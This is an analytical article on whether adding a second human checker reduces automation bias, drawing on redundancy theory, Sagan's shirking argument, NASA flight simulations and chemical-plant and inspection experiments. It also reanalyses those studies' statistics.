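# Whether second crew members and double reading reduce automation bias

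## What a second person is supposed to add

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It occurs mostly when people supervise equipment that is nearly always right, such as pilots with an autopilot, operators in the control room of a chemical plant, and radiologists whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan. They have little reason to look closely, so they miss the rare mistake. A common remedy is to give two or more people the same checking task, so that one can catch what another misses. Researchers call this human redundancy. Organisations that draft reports and plans with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have to decide whether to add reviewers for the same reason.

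The second person adds value only by catching errors that the first one misses. A mediocre second checker who misses different cases from the first may therefore add much more than an excellent one who misses exactly the same cases.

### Omission and commission errors

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two types. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automation did not announce it, as when a driver relies on a parking sensor and backs into a low post that the sensor missed. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. The British Post Office scandal, which the paper also describes, looks like a commission error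 by an institution. The Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches, were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement.

To catch a commission error, the second person has to look up the information that contradicts the machine. Omission errors require the second person to be searching already, because the display shows no warning that would prompt either person to act. A second person who looks only at the machine's output will catch the errors that are obvious from it and few others.

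### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, two people monitor the same process at the same time. Either can step in, and each knows the other is there. Cockpits and plant control rooms work roughly this way.

In a blinded second check, the second person assesses the same case without knowing the first person's verdict, as some breast-screening programmes require of the second radiologist. Non-blinded checks are common in offices, where a manager countersigns a document that a colleague has already approved. This is quicker and lets the second person concentrate on whatever troubled the first, but they know the first verdict before they assess the case.

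In arbitration, one or more people make a further decision, usually when two checkers disagree. It is used largely to reduce false alarms. If a flag from either checker is enough to stop a case, two checkers who each wrongly flag 5% of good cases will together stop up to 10% of them, and an arbiter can release many of the cases stopped wrongly. But an arbiter who sees only disagreements never sees an error that both checkers missed, because they agreed on that case.

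### The arithmetic of redundancy

The case for a second checker comes from engineering. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor, who used the example of a car with two separate brake circuits in his writing on redundancy in government. If each circuit fails one time in ten and neither affects the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit reduces that to one in a thousand. By the same reasoning, two checkers who each miss one error in ten should both miss only one in a hundred.

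Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent, meaning that the first checker missing a case doesn't change the chance that the second will miss it too. This condition is hard to meet even for hardware. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant components rarely fail independently, for instance because the same external loads act on both, though adding one generally lowers the chance that the system fails.

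Work on software provides a more exact rule. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several programmers write the same program separately and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, asked how much this would help if the programmers truly worked independently. They defined the "intensity" of an input as the proportion of a population of programmers whose versions would fail on it. This proportion is close to zero for some inputs and high for others.

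The same reasoning carries over to checkers. Take one particular machine error and let *m* be the share of comparable checkers who would miss it. Two checkers picked at random, with no contact between them, both miss that error with probability *m*². To get the overall figure, average *m*² across all the errors that come up. The average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance, the standard measure of how widely values spread around their mean. Hence:

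**chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases**

If some errors are harder to spot than others, two similar checkers will tend to miss the hard ones together, even if they work in separate rooms. Their misses are independent only if every case is equally hard, because only then is the variance in difficulty zero. Eckhardt and Lee proved the equivalent result for programs, and stressed that they assumed only that the versions were selected independently, not that they failed independently.

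To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 80% of a machine's errors are visible, such as a total that is plainly too large, and each checker misses 10% of them. The other 20% are plausible errors, such as a wrong date in the right year, and each checker misses 90% of those.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | One checker misses | Two checkers both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 80% | 10% | 1% |
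| Plausible | 20% | 90% | 81% |
| All errors | 100% | 26% | 17% |

If misses were independent, the pair would miss 26% of 26% of errors, or 6.8%. They actually miss 17%, and the variance accounts for the 10.2-point difference. The second checker is as able as the first, but misses 65% of the remaining errors because the first has already caught most of the easy ones. Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. A third lowers the miss rate to 14.7%, and it would take eleven to get below the 6.8% expected from two independent checkers.

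A checker who works differently helps more. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that programmers develop by different methods. They showed that such diversity lowers the chance of joint failure, and that in theory the versions could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. In the formula, the product of the two average miss rates replaces the square, and the covariance of the two miss rates replaces the variance. Covariance measures whether the cases hard for one checker are also hard for the other, and it can be negative.

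To continue the invented example, suppose the second checker ignores how the output looks and traces claims back to their sources, missing 90% of the visible errors but only 10% of the plausible ones. Alone, this checker misses 74% of all errors, but the two together miss only 9%, about half of what two good but similar checkers miss. Few real checkers will complement each other this well. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the later work and found clear evidence that diverse versions make systems somewhat more reliable, no agreement about how much, and no defensible case for assuming that the versions fail independently.

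### How independence gets lost

The most common reason both people miss the same error is that they work from the same information. If a sensor has failed, or a summary leaves out the one document that contradicts it, two careful readers are both likely to miss the problem. The variance term captures this, because the error is hard to catch for everyone who relies on that source alone. Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second doesn't help with this, but giving the second checker another source of information might.

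Knowing the earlier verdict causes a separate problem. A second checker who learns that a colleague has passed a case may look less hard, or may read a doubtful detail in the colleague's favour, and this happens on the very cases that the first checker got wrong. In the invented example, suppose that knowing about a pass raises the second person's miss rate on visible errors from 10% to 40%. The pair then misses 19% of all errors instead of 17%. The formula above leaves out this effect because it assumes that neither checker influences the other.

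The remaining cause is reduced effort. People often put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this effect in people supervising a simulated chemical plant. They base their explanation on earlier work by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, who proposed that people exert themselves on a joint task only as far as they expect their own effort to make a difference to a result they value. One diligent person can often complete a cross-check alone, so someone who believes that a partner is doing it has a reason to skip it. How good the partner seems may matter too. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) started from the view that motivation in a redundant system depends on how reliable and accurate a person thinks its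 other parts are.

Loafing changes each checker's own miss rate rather than making the two checkers' misses correlated. It still breaks the calculation, which depends on the first checker working as carefully after the second arrives as before. If their misses are independent, each checker's miss rate would have to rise from 10% to about 32%, a large drop in care, before the pair did no better than one person working alone. Where checkers share blind spots, there is less benefit to lose, but in the invented example each would still have to miss 35% of the visible errors, instead of 10%, to cancel it.

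### Sagan's argument that more can be worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that adding people can make a system less reliable. He made the case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, he gives three mechanisms.

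The first mechanism is a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail. Each engine added to an aircraft raises the chance that one will still be running if the others stop, but also the chance that one will explode or catch fire and destroy the rest. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site raises the chance of hiring one who secretly works for the attackers. The second mechanism is loafing, which Sagan calls "social shirking". He thought engineers had neglected it because mechanical parts, unlike people in an organisation, are not aware that they have a backup.

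The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take larger risks. Sagan's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second as a backup to the first. On the cold night before the launch, four senior managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. Historians dispute this reading of the decision, and Sagan sets it against two rival accounts, production pressure and a gradual acceptance of abnormal risk. There is less dispute about the physical failure, in which the cold stiffened both seals, so a single cause defeated both safeguards.

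Sagan also put a number on shirking, a loss of 15% with each added person, which later writers often repeat. Bunn (2004) explains the calculation in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a comment in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so individual effectiveness falls from 75% to 60, 45, 30, 15 and finally 0% with six guards. Bunn then changes the assumption so that each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95. The totals below follow from these rules if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

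| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | No shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

Cymek and colleagues summarise Sagan's result as a gain for crews of two or three, with larger crews doing worse than a single operator. On these figures, however, a crew of four does as well as a lone guard, and the loss begins with the fifth person. Adding a second person helps in all four columns. The 15% illustration shows the risk of adding too many people, but it does not support the claim that two are worse than one. It also leaves out shared blind spots, which would reduce the gain from a second person in every column.

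Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that each guard's effectiveness falls to nothing once there are more than a handful. That is evidence of what managers believe, not of how guards perform. His stronger objection is that no public data exist on the size of the effect, and that larger forces could have the opposite effect. Guards who expect to be outgunned may flee, while a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its most sensitive tasks, so that no insider does them alone.

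Sagan and Bunn assume a rate of shirking, while Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives one from incentives. In Cheng's model, team members watch for errors separately, all suffer the same penalty if one gets through, and attention takes effort. As the team grows, each member's attention is less likely to decide the outcome, so each member relaxes. Whether the team improves depends on how steeply the effort needed rises as a person's miss rate falls. In the simplest case, where each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort, the relaxation exactly cancels the benefit of adding people, and a team of ten lets through as many errors as one person. Extra people help if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and do harm if it takes less. The model leaves out professional pride and the embarrassment of being the one who missed something, so it probably overstates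 loafing among people who care about the work.

Other specialists thought Sagan had taken his argument too far. Yellman (2006) replied in *Redundancy in Designs* that the article overemphasised the pitfalls. According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily perform the whole function alone. The same doubt applies to two reviewers who divide a document between them, because each page still gets only one check. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a guard force supported part of Sagan's case. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the infiltration problem, but overcompensation did not make larger forces less secure. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what would follow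 if they were true, but not how strong the effects are in practice.

Bunn recommended comparing how guard forces of different sizes performed in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage. But he cautioned that guards know when an exercise is under way, and people who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

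## One-person and two-person crews in the NASA-funded flight simulations

Laboratory experiments partly avoid Bunn's problem by hiding a few failures in a long series of routine events, so participants know they are in an experiment but not which moment is the test. In the 1990s two psychologists, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, used this method to study automation bias in simulated flight. They ran one experiment on two-person crews with students and another with professional pilots, and concluded from both that a second crew member does not solve the problem of automation bias.

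### One person, with and without an automated aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, begins with people working alone. Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick at a desktop computer to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker. If one of several gauges entered its red zone, they had to press the button for that gauge, and if three entered their red zones together, they had to press a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

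Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and gave instructions for responding. Everyone faced the same 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, giving each student six chances to make an omission error, and gave a wrong instruction on six others, creating six chances for a commission error. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

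Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, so the events were not hard to see. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

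The students who used the aid guessed that it announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain these results. A better predictor was whether they felt that the aid let them "off-load" responsibility. Students who agreed that it did made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered these questions after the task, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why. Still, the pattern looks a lot like social loafing with a machine as the partner. If so, a person working with an aid is already sharing the task, and adding a second person would make a team of three.

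### The student crews

Skitka had reasons to expect either result from adding a second person. People often do better at easy tasks when others are present, an effect known as social facilitation, so a partner might make a student more attentive. But there was also evidence that people loaf in groups on tasks of this type. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

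In the crew experiment, 144 students worked as 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. They did the same flight task, all with the aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but over four trials instead of eight, so its failures were probably about twice as frequent as before.

The experimenters randomly picked one student in each pair to be the pilot, who handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, and made the other the co-pilot. They told both students they were responsible for monitoring the display, but also gave the co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

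The experiment also tested two other remedies. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told the first group that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and told the second group that they must. They told the third group that they must check, and also explained what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to prevent them.

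On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no statistically significant difference to either figure, meaning no difference too large to put down to chance. The "Verify" prompt made none either. Training made no difference to omission errors, but it did affect commission errors:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
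|---|---|---|
| Could check the aid | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Must check the aid | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Must check, and taught about both errors | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The training effect is probably weaker than reported. Skitka gives an *F* ratio (the variation between groups divided by the variation within them) of 12.80. With 32 crews in each group, the averages and standard deviations in the table imply a ratio of about 3.8. The reported number is close to the between-group variation before that division, so it may be a slip. A ratio of 3.8 is still statistically significant, but on these figures only the gap between the top and bottom rows is clearly larger than chance would produce. The report also presents the gap between the second and third rows as established. The crews with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

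The training helped only with commission errors, probably because even a trained student has no cue to start checking when an event is unannounced.

### What the student experiment could have detected

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal article on the experiment, reported that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. That claim is stronger than the data can support, because the experiment only failed to detect a difference. How informative that result is depends on how large a difference the experiment could detect.

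The reported standard deviation was 1.81 missed events, and there were 48 crews of each size. These figures give a margin of error of roughly 0.7 events on the difference between solo students and pairs. If pairs really missed 0.7 fewer events, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time.

The table below shows the same calculation for co-pilots of different quality. It uses 1.85 as the number of events a student misses alone and assumes that the pilot stays as careful as a student working alone.

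| Share of the pilot's misses that the co-pilot catches | Events the pair misses, out of six | Chance that the experiment detects the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | about 1 in 4 |
| 40% | 1.1 | about 1 in 2 |
| 50% | 0.9 | about 7 in 10 |
| 69% (as good as the pilot, and independent) | 0.6 | over 9 in 10 |

The last row shows the engineer's ideal, in which two people check independently. Students working alone missed 31% of the unannounced events, so two students whose misses were independent would both miss about 10% of them, or 0.6 out of six. The experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large, so it is good evidence that the pairs did not work like two independent checkers. The same holds for commission errors, where independent checking would have cut the average from 3.25 to about 1.8.

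The experiment is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit. A co-pilot who caught a quarter of the pilot's misses would be well worth having in a real cockpit, but this experiment would probably not have detected that benefit.

These calculations use the reported averages and standard deviations because the report's description of how omission errors were distributed is inconsistent with them. According to the report, 51% of participants made at least one omission error and fewer than 30% made three or more. For the average to be 1.85, the students who made three or more would have had to miss nearly five events each, which would make the standard deviation larger than the one reported. If the reported standard deviation is wrong, the margin of error would also change.

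Shared blind spots are unlikely to fully explain why adding a second crew member produced no large gain. Under the formula for two similar checkers, the benefit would shrink to 0.7 events only if the six events differed enormously in difficulty, for example if nobody missed three of them and students missed the other three 62% of the time. Such a difference is possible but extreme for simple events that students without an aid almost never missed.

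Loafing could more easily explain why pairs did no better than single students. If each member of a pair missed 56% of the events instead of 31%, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same event about 31% of the time, the same rate as one student alone. The comparison can't test this because it counted each crew's errors but not how often each student checked the instruments, which later experiments measured directly.

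The co-pilot's role is a simpler possible explanation. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and so could check the gauges only part of the time at best. A co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red zone still had to get the pilot to press the button within ten seconds, before the gauge returned to normal. The co-pilot also didn't reduce the pilot's workload, since the pilot did all the steering and responding, just like a student flying alone. Many workplaces have a similar arrangement, in which the second person is expected to check a colleague's work while doing a separate job. But this setup doesn't test what two people can do when both give their full attention to checking.

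The experiment was also too small to show whether training or prompts help pairs in particular. Its two crew sizes, three kinds of training and two display conditions made twelve combinations, with an average of only eight crews in each.

### Professional pilots and the false engine fire

Students who take part for course credit have little at stake and no training as a crew, so the same researchers also studied professional pilots, first alone and then in crews.

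Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published the solo study, *Automation Bias*, in 1998. Pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false warning of an engine fire. The study used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the work of a cockpit.

Mosier (2009) reports in a later review, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, that pilots afterwards justified shutting down the engine by recalling several other indicators that had confirmed the fire, though none of them had been present. The researchers called this a phantom memory.

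Mosier et al. (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, then put professional two-person crews through simulated flights. The study did not test pairs against individuals, although it reported that automation bias persisted in crews "compared with solo performers". According to Skitka's report to NASA, the simulation at Ames used only two-person crews and had no equivalent group of single pilots, and this was the main reason for running the student experiment. The crew paper's stated aim was to find out whether the error rates from earlier work, with single pilots and with teams of students, would also hold for professional aircrews.

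The crews' results can therefore be compared only with those of other people tested on other occasions. The comparison can show that professional crews still make these errors, although many people would have expected a trained crew to catch them. Showing that the second pilot made no difference would have required single pilots to fly the same routes under the same conditions, with random assignment deciding who flew alone. Without such a group, any effect of the second pilot cannot be separated from the effects of differences in the pilots, the events and the instructions. Some of the crews also received training about automation bias or prompts to verify, which earlier solo pilots may not have had.

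Neither remedy had a detectable effect on the professional crews. In the student experiment, by contrast, teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors. That improvement was modest after statistical correction, so it may have been partly due to chance. The experienced pilots may also have already known what the training taught. The best predictors of a crew's performance were the importance of the event and how well the crew had done on a separate baseline flight. Differences between crews thus seem to have mattered more than the experimenters' interventions.

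The phantom memory appeared in the crews as well, which is a problem for any check that relies on asking a colleague what they saw. Suppose one pilot notices the fire warning and the other asks whether anything else confirms it. The first pilot may answer yes in good faith, and the second then has what looks like independent confirmation, although both are relying on the same false warning. The problem is worse if Mosier is right that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect instead of what is there, because two pilots with similar training and careers are likely to expect the same things. A reading directly from the instruments would be much better evidence than either pilot's recollection.

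How much a second person could help with commission errors also depends on why people make them. Skitka distinguished two explanations. People may follow the machine's instruction without checking the other indicators, or they may check, notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. In the first case, a partner could prevent the error by reading out the gauges. In the second, reading them out would achieve little, and the partner would have to argue that the gauges are right and the machine is wrong. She also considered a general preference for acting over doing nothing, which would make people act on a fire warning whatever its source. A second pilot with the same preference would offer little protection against the error.

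The solo-pilot study does give one reason to think a colleague might help. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, when Mosier and colleagues tried to create accountability experimentally, performance did not change significantly. The difference may therefore come from the kind of pilot who feels accountable rather than from anything an employer could bring about. A second crew member could also make a pilot feel more accountable, as someone to answer to, or less accountable, as someone to share the responsibility with.

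### Pilots who flew both alone and in pairs

A later simulator study compared one-person and two-person crews, which the Ames experiment did not, although it was not about automation bias. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes this research, in which NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration examined whether airliners could fly with a smaller crew. Thirty-six airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737-800 formed 18 crews and flew a simulator of that aircraft between Denver and Albuquerque. They flew as normal pairs, as pairs in which one pilot rested during the cruise, and alone. Some flights were routine, and others involved failures such as a fuel leak or a rudder trim that moved by itself.

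During the failures, pairs used checklists more consistently and accurately than pilots in the other two arrangements, and they kept closer to the intended flight path. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload. When it passed a certain point, they began to drop tasks, which led to errors and missed steps. Pairs also made errors, and every flight landed safely. The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, but airline pilots have a professional interest in keeping two-person crews.

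Most of these failures gave the pilots a problem to manage, rather than an aid that gave no warning or a false instruction. The scenario closest to automation bias had unreliable airspeed readings, so the pilots had to work out that an instrument was wrong. The researchers had not finished analysing the pilots' errors when they published, so the study does not show whether pairs were better at working this out.

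A second person may reduce automation errors without acting as an independent checker, by taking over the radio or the checklist so that the first pilot has time to notice conflicting instrument readings. Mosier reports that in an experiment she published with colleagues in 2007, pilots who met contradictory information took longer to diagnose the problem and double-checked more. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed less accurately. The student co-pilots could not give the student pilots extra time because they were busy with their sums.

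## Experiments on pairs who monitor a machine or check in turn

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin measured directly whether partners loaf, using a task that records every check. Participants play an operator in a chemical plant's control room and do three jobs at once on one screen. Two jobs mainly keep them busy. They work out how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each sum, and they open and close valves in a set order to change the coolant in two vessels. The third job is to supervise an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers.

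For each chamber, the system displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. Each diagnosis depends on two readings, which stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so a full cross-check means opening both. The chamber disappears after five seconds unless the operator starts checking, and each click adds three seconds. The computer logs the clicks, and the number of full cross-checks is a measure of effort.

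### Two operators at the same time

Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people who believed a partner was supervising the same system checked it less and ran a higher risk of omission errors. The researchers could not tell whether pairs still did better than one person, because people working alone already checked nearly everything.

In a 2016 experiment, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, 35 of them students, each supervise 144 chambers over 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The others met a partner, who then sat at the next workstation behind a partition, and the two were not allowed to talk. The experimenters told each pair that only their joint result would count, and that a failure caught by either partner would count for both. Everyone had heard that the system might fail, but it never did.

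| | Chambers fully cross-checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| Each person with a partner | 84.6 | 59% |
| The pair together | 125.0 | 87% |
| *Calculated:* two independent people, each checking as much as a person alone | 137.0 | 95% |
| *Calculated:* two independent people, each checking as much as a person with a partner | 119.5 | 83% |

People with a partner made a quarter fewer checks than people working alone, a statistically significant difference. Each pair together covered 12.7 more chambers than one person, but this difference was not significant. If two people had each independently skipped 22% of the chambers, as the soloists did, both would have skipped the same chamber only about 5% of the time. Together they would have covered 137 chambers, 24.7 more than one person. Reduced effort therefore removed about half of the possible gain.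 According to the paper's abstract, loafing can "fully compensate" for the gain, but that would be true only if the 12.7 extra chambers were due to chance.

The last row of the table helps show whether pairs missed chambers because each person checked less or because both partners tended to skip the same ones. Partners who each checked 59% of the chambers independently would have covered about 119 between them. The real pairs covered slightly more, so they didn't tend to skip the same chambers, and the whole shortfall came from each person checking less.

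The test comparing pairs with single people apparently counted each pair's score twice, once for each member. If the two groups were the same size, there were 18 people working alone and nine pairs, which makes 27 scores. But the paper reports 34 degrees of freedom, which, with two groups, corresponds to 36 scores. Double counting makes a result look more precise than it is. Counting each pair once would leave the difference even further from significance and widen the margin of error to roughly 20 chambers in either direction. The result is therefore compatible both with a second person adding nothing and with loafing having no effect on the pair's performance. The evidence that individuals reduce their effort is much better, since several experiments found it.

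The change over time is more worrying than the averages. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clear in the first eight minutes and then nearly vanished, apart from one later four-minute block. Yet people with partners did not report being less motivated than people working alone. They did feel less responsible for supervising, which was the purpose of the instructions.

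### Telling people that they will get individual feedback

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did the checking, making each person's share visible should help. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) tested this with 46 people in three groups. One group worked alone, and the other two worked with a supposed partner. In one of the partnered groups, the experimenters promised to track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it afterwards. People with a partner and no promise of feedback checked least and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The promise of feedback reduced the effect.

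*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Dietlind Cymek, describes two further experiments with the same three conditions. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even combined, the two partners did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

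A loss of 25% per person does not usually cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose someone working alone finds 80% of the failures. Two partners would then find 60% each and, if their misses were independent, 84% between them. The pair does worse than one person only if that person would find more than about 89% alone. But an experiment could easily fail to detect a gain of four percentage points, and the gain would disappear if the partners were even slightly more likely to miss the same failures. Either way, an employer would be paying a second salary for little or no improvement.

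The feedback was due only after the session, so the expectation of it changed people's behaviour. Telling people to expect feedback is therefore a cheap remedy wherever a computer can record who opened what, though it may not work everywhere. Mosier and colleagues tried to make solo pilots accountable and found no detectable effect, perhaps because pilots without a partner loafed less to begin with.

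### One checker after the other

In many workplaces, the two people check in turn. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022, again with three simultaneous tasks set in a chemical plant. For one task, participants checked the quality of chemical products alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second. In one experiment the second checker did not see the first checker's verdicts, and in the other they saw verdicts that were nearly always right.

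*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found no loafing when the second check was blinded. When it was not, the first checkers worked as hard as people working alone, but the second checkers checked substantially less and missed more of the remaining defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other work. Pairs still found more defects than single people in both experiments.

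The blinded result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 one. In both experiments, people knew that someone else was doing the same job, could not see that person's results, and had other tasks to do. Theories of loafing predict that people will slack whenever nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, which should apply equally to a blinded check. One difference is that the partners in 2016 worked at the same time, so each may have assumed that the other was dealing with the chamber on the screen. No experiment has tested that explanation.

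Cymek's 2024 paper repeated the comparison without the competing tasks. Participants had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F in 320 images of grainy noise made to resemble mammograms. One image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred except in a small window that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image a person had uncovered and for how long. A coloured frame warned people who took more than about nine seconds on an image.

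In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. In the second, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks so that the partner appeared to find every target in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Blinded: targets found | Non-blinded: targets found in the last quarter |
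|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| The pair together | 71% | 67% |
| *Calculated:* two people like the one in the first row, with independent misses | 64% | 59% |

Here the pairs found far more targets than people working alone, and this time the degrees of freedom show that Cymek counted each pair once. The differences between the individual groups were not significant, so the blinded experiment gives no sign of loafing. In the non-blinded experiment, second inspectors spent less time per image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). Cymek suggests that the larger drop in 2022 came from the competing tasks, which give people a reason to save effort.

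The pairs even did better than would be expected of two people working independently, but only because their members happened to do better individually. Inspectors who find 50% and 46% of the targets would find 73% between them if their misses were independent, close to the 71% that the blinded pairs found. Results this close to independence are unusual, and the task is probably the reason. People missed letters scattered at random in noise mainly because they were hurrying, and another person hurrying through the same image will often find a different letter. The task had no plausible errors that nearly everyone would accept, the kind for which a similar second checker adds least according to the redundancy formula.

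The figure for the non-blinded pairs needs more caution. Cymek combined the second inspectors' results with those of a real first inspector, but the second inspectors had seen scripted marks instead of that person's. In a real non-blinded check, the second inspector reacts to what the first has marked and overlooked. A first inspector who found only 44% of the targets might have prompted the second to search harder, as Cymek points out, or might have drawn attention away from unmarked places. The experiment tests how people behave after a reliable partner has a lapse, and it cannot show which kind of double check works better.

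Two people also raise more false alarms than one. Blinded pairs made 3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone. In the non-blinded experiment, pairs made 4.3 and people alone made 1.6. The second inspectors in that experiment made only 0.4 on average. They seem to have become reluctant to add their own marks after watching a partner who was right every time.

These gains contradict a slightly earlier review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023), which collected nine studies from outside healthcare: two in aviation, three on chemical manufacturing and four on proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. But counting studies this way means taking every non-significant result as evidence against the second person. The 2016 chemical-plant experiment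 would count as a failure, although its pairs made 11% more checks than single people and the study was too small to show whether that was chance.

### When the first checker is nearly always right

Improving the first check can make the second one worse, because people check differently depending on how reliable the first checker seems. Conte and Jacobs had people check student transcripts containing 12 planted errors, working alone, before a partner or after a partner. The partner might be a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. Participants who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors than those working alone, but those who followed a less reliable checker did not.

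In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had apparently already inspected and marked. This second group had watched the robot photograph a tray of boards and could hear it moving behind a partition, but the experimenters had prepared its marks in advance. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the images but omitted five in the last quarter.

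The analysis covered 42 people. Those working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3 and so made more than twice as many omission errors (1.7 against 0.8). The reported *p* value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had registered their prediction beforehand, so the one-sided test is defensible, but the result needs repeating with more people.

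The researchers had also predicted a drop in effort, but did not find one. Both groups uncovered around nine-tenths of each board and spent equally long on it. People working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, much as pilots in an earlier study by Sarter and colleagues scanned a cockpit display without registering that the autopilot was in the wrong mode. This is also a problem for the chemical-plant task, where opening both readings counts as a check even if the person doesn't take them in. It also limits what an employer can learn from a log of who opened which file. If feedback were based on how many errors a person caught, it would be harder to do well by clicking without paying attention.

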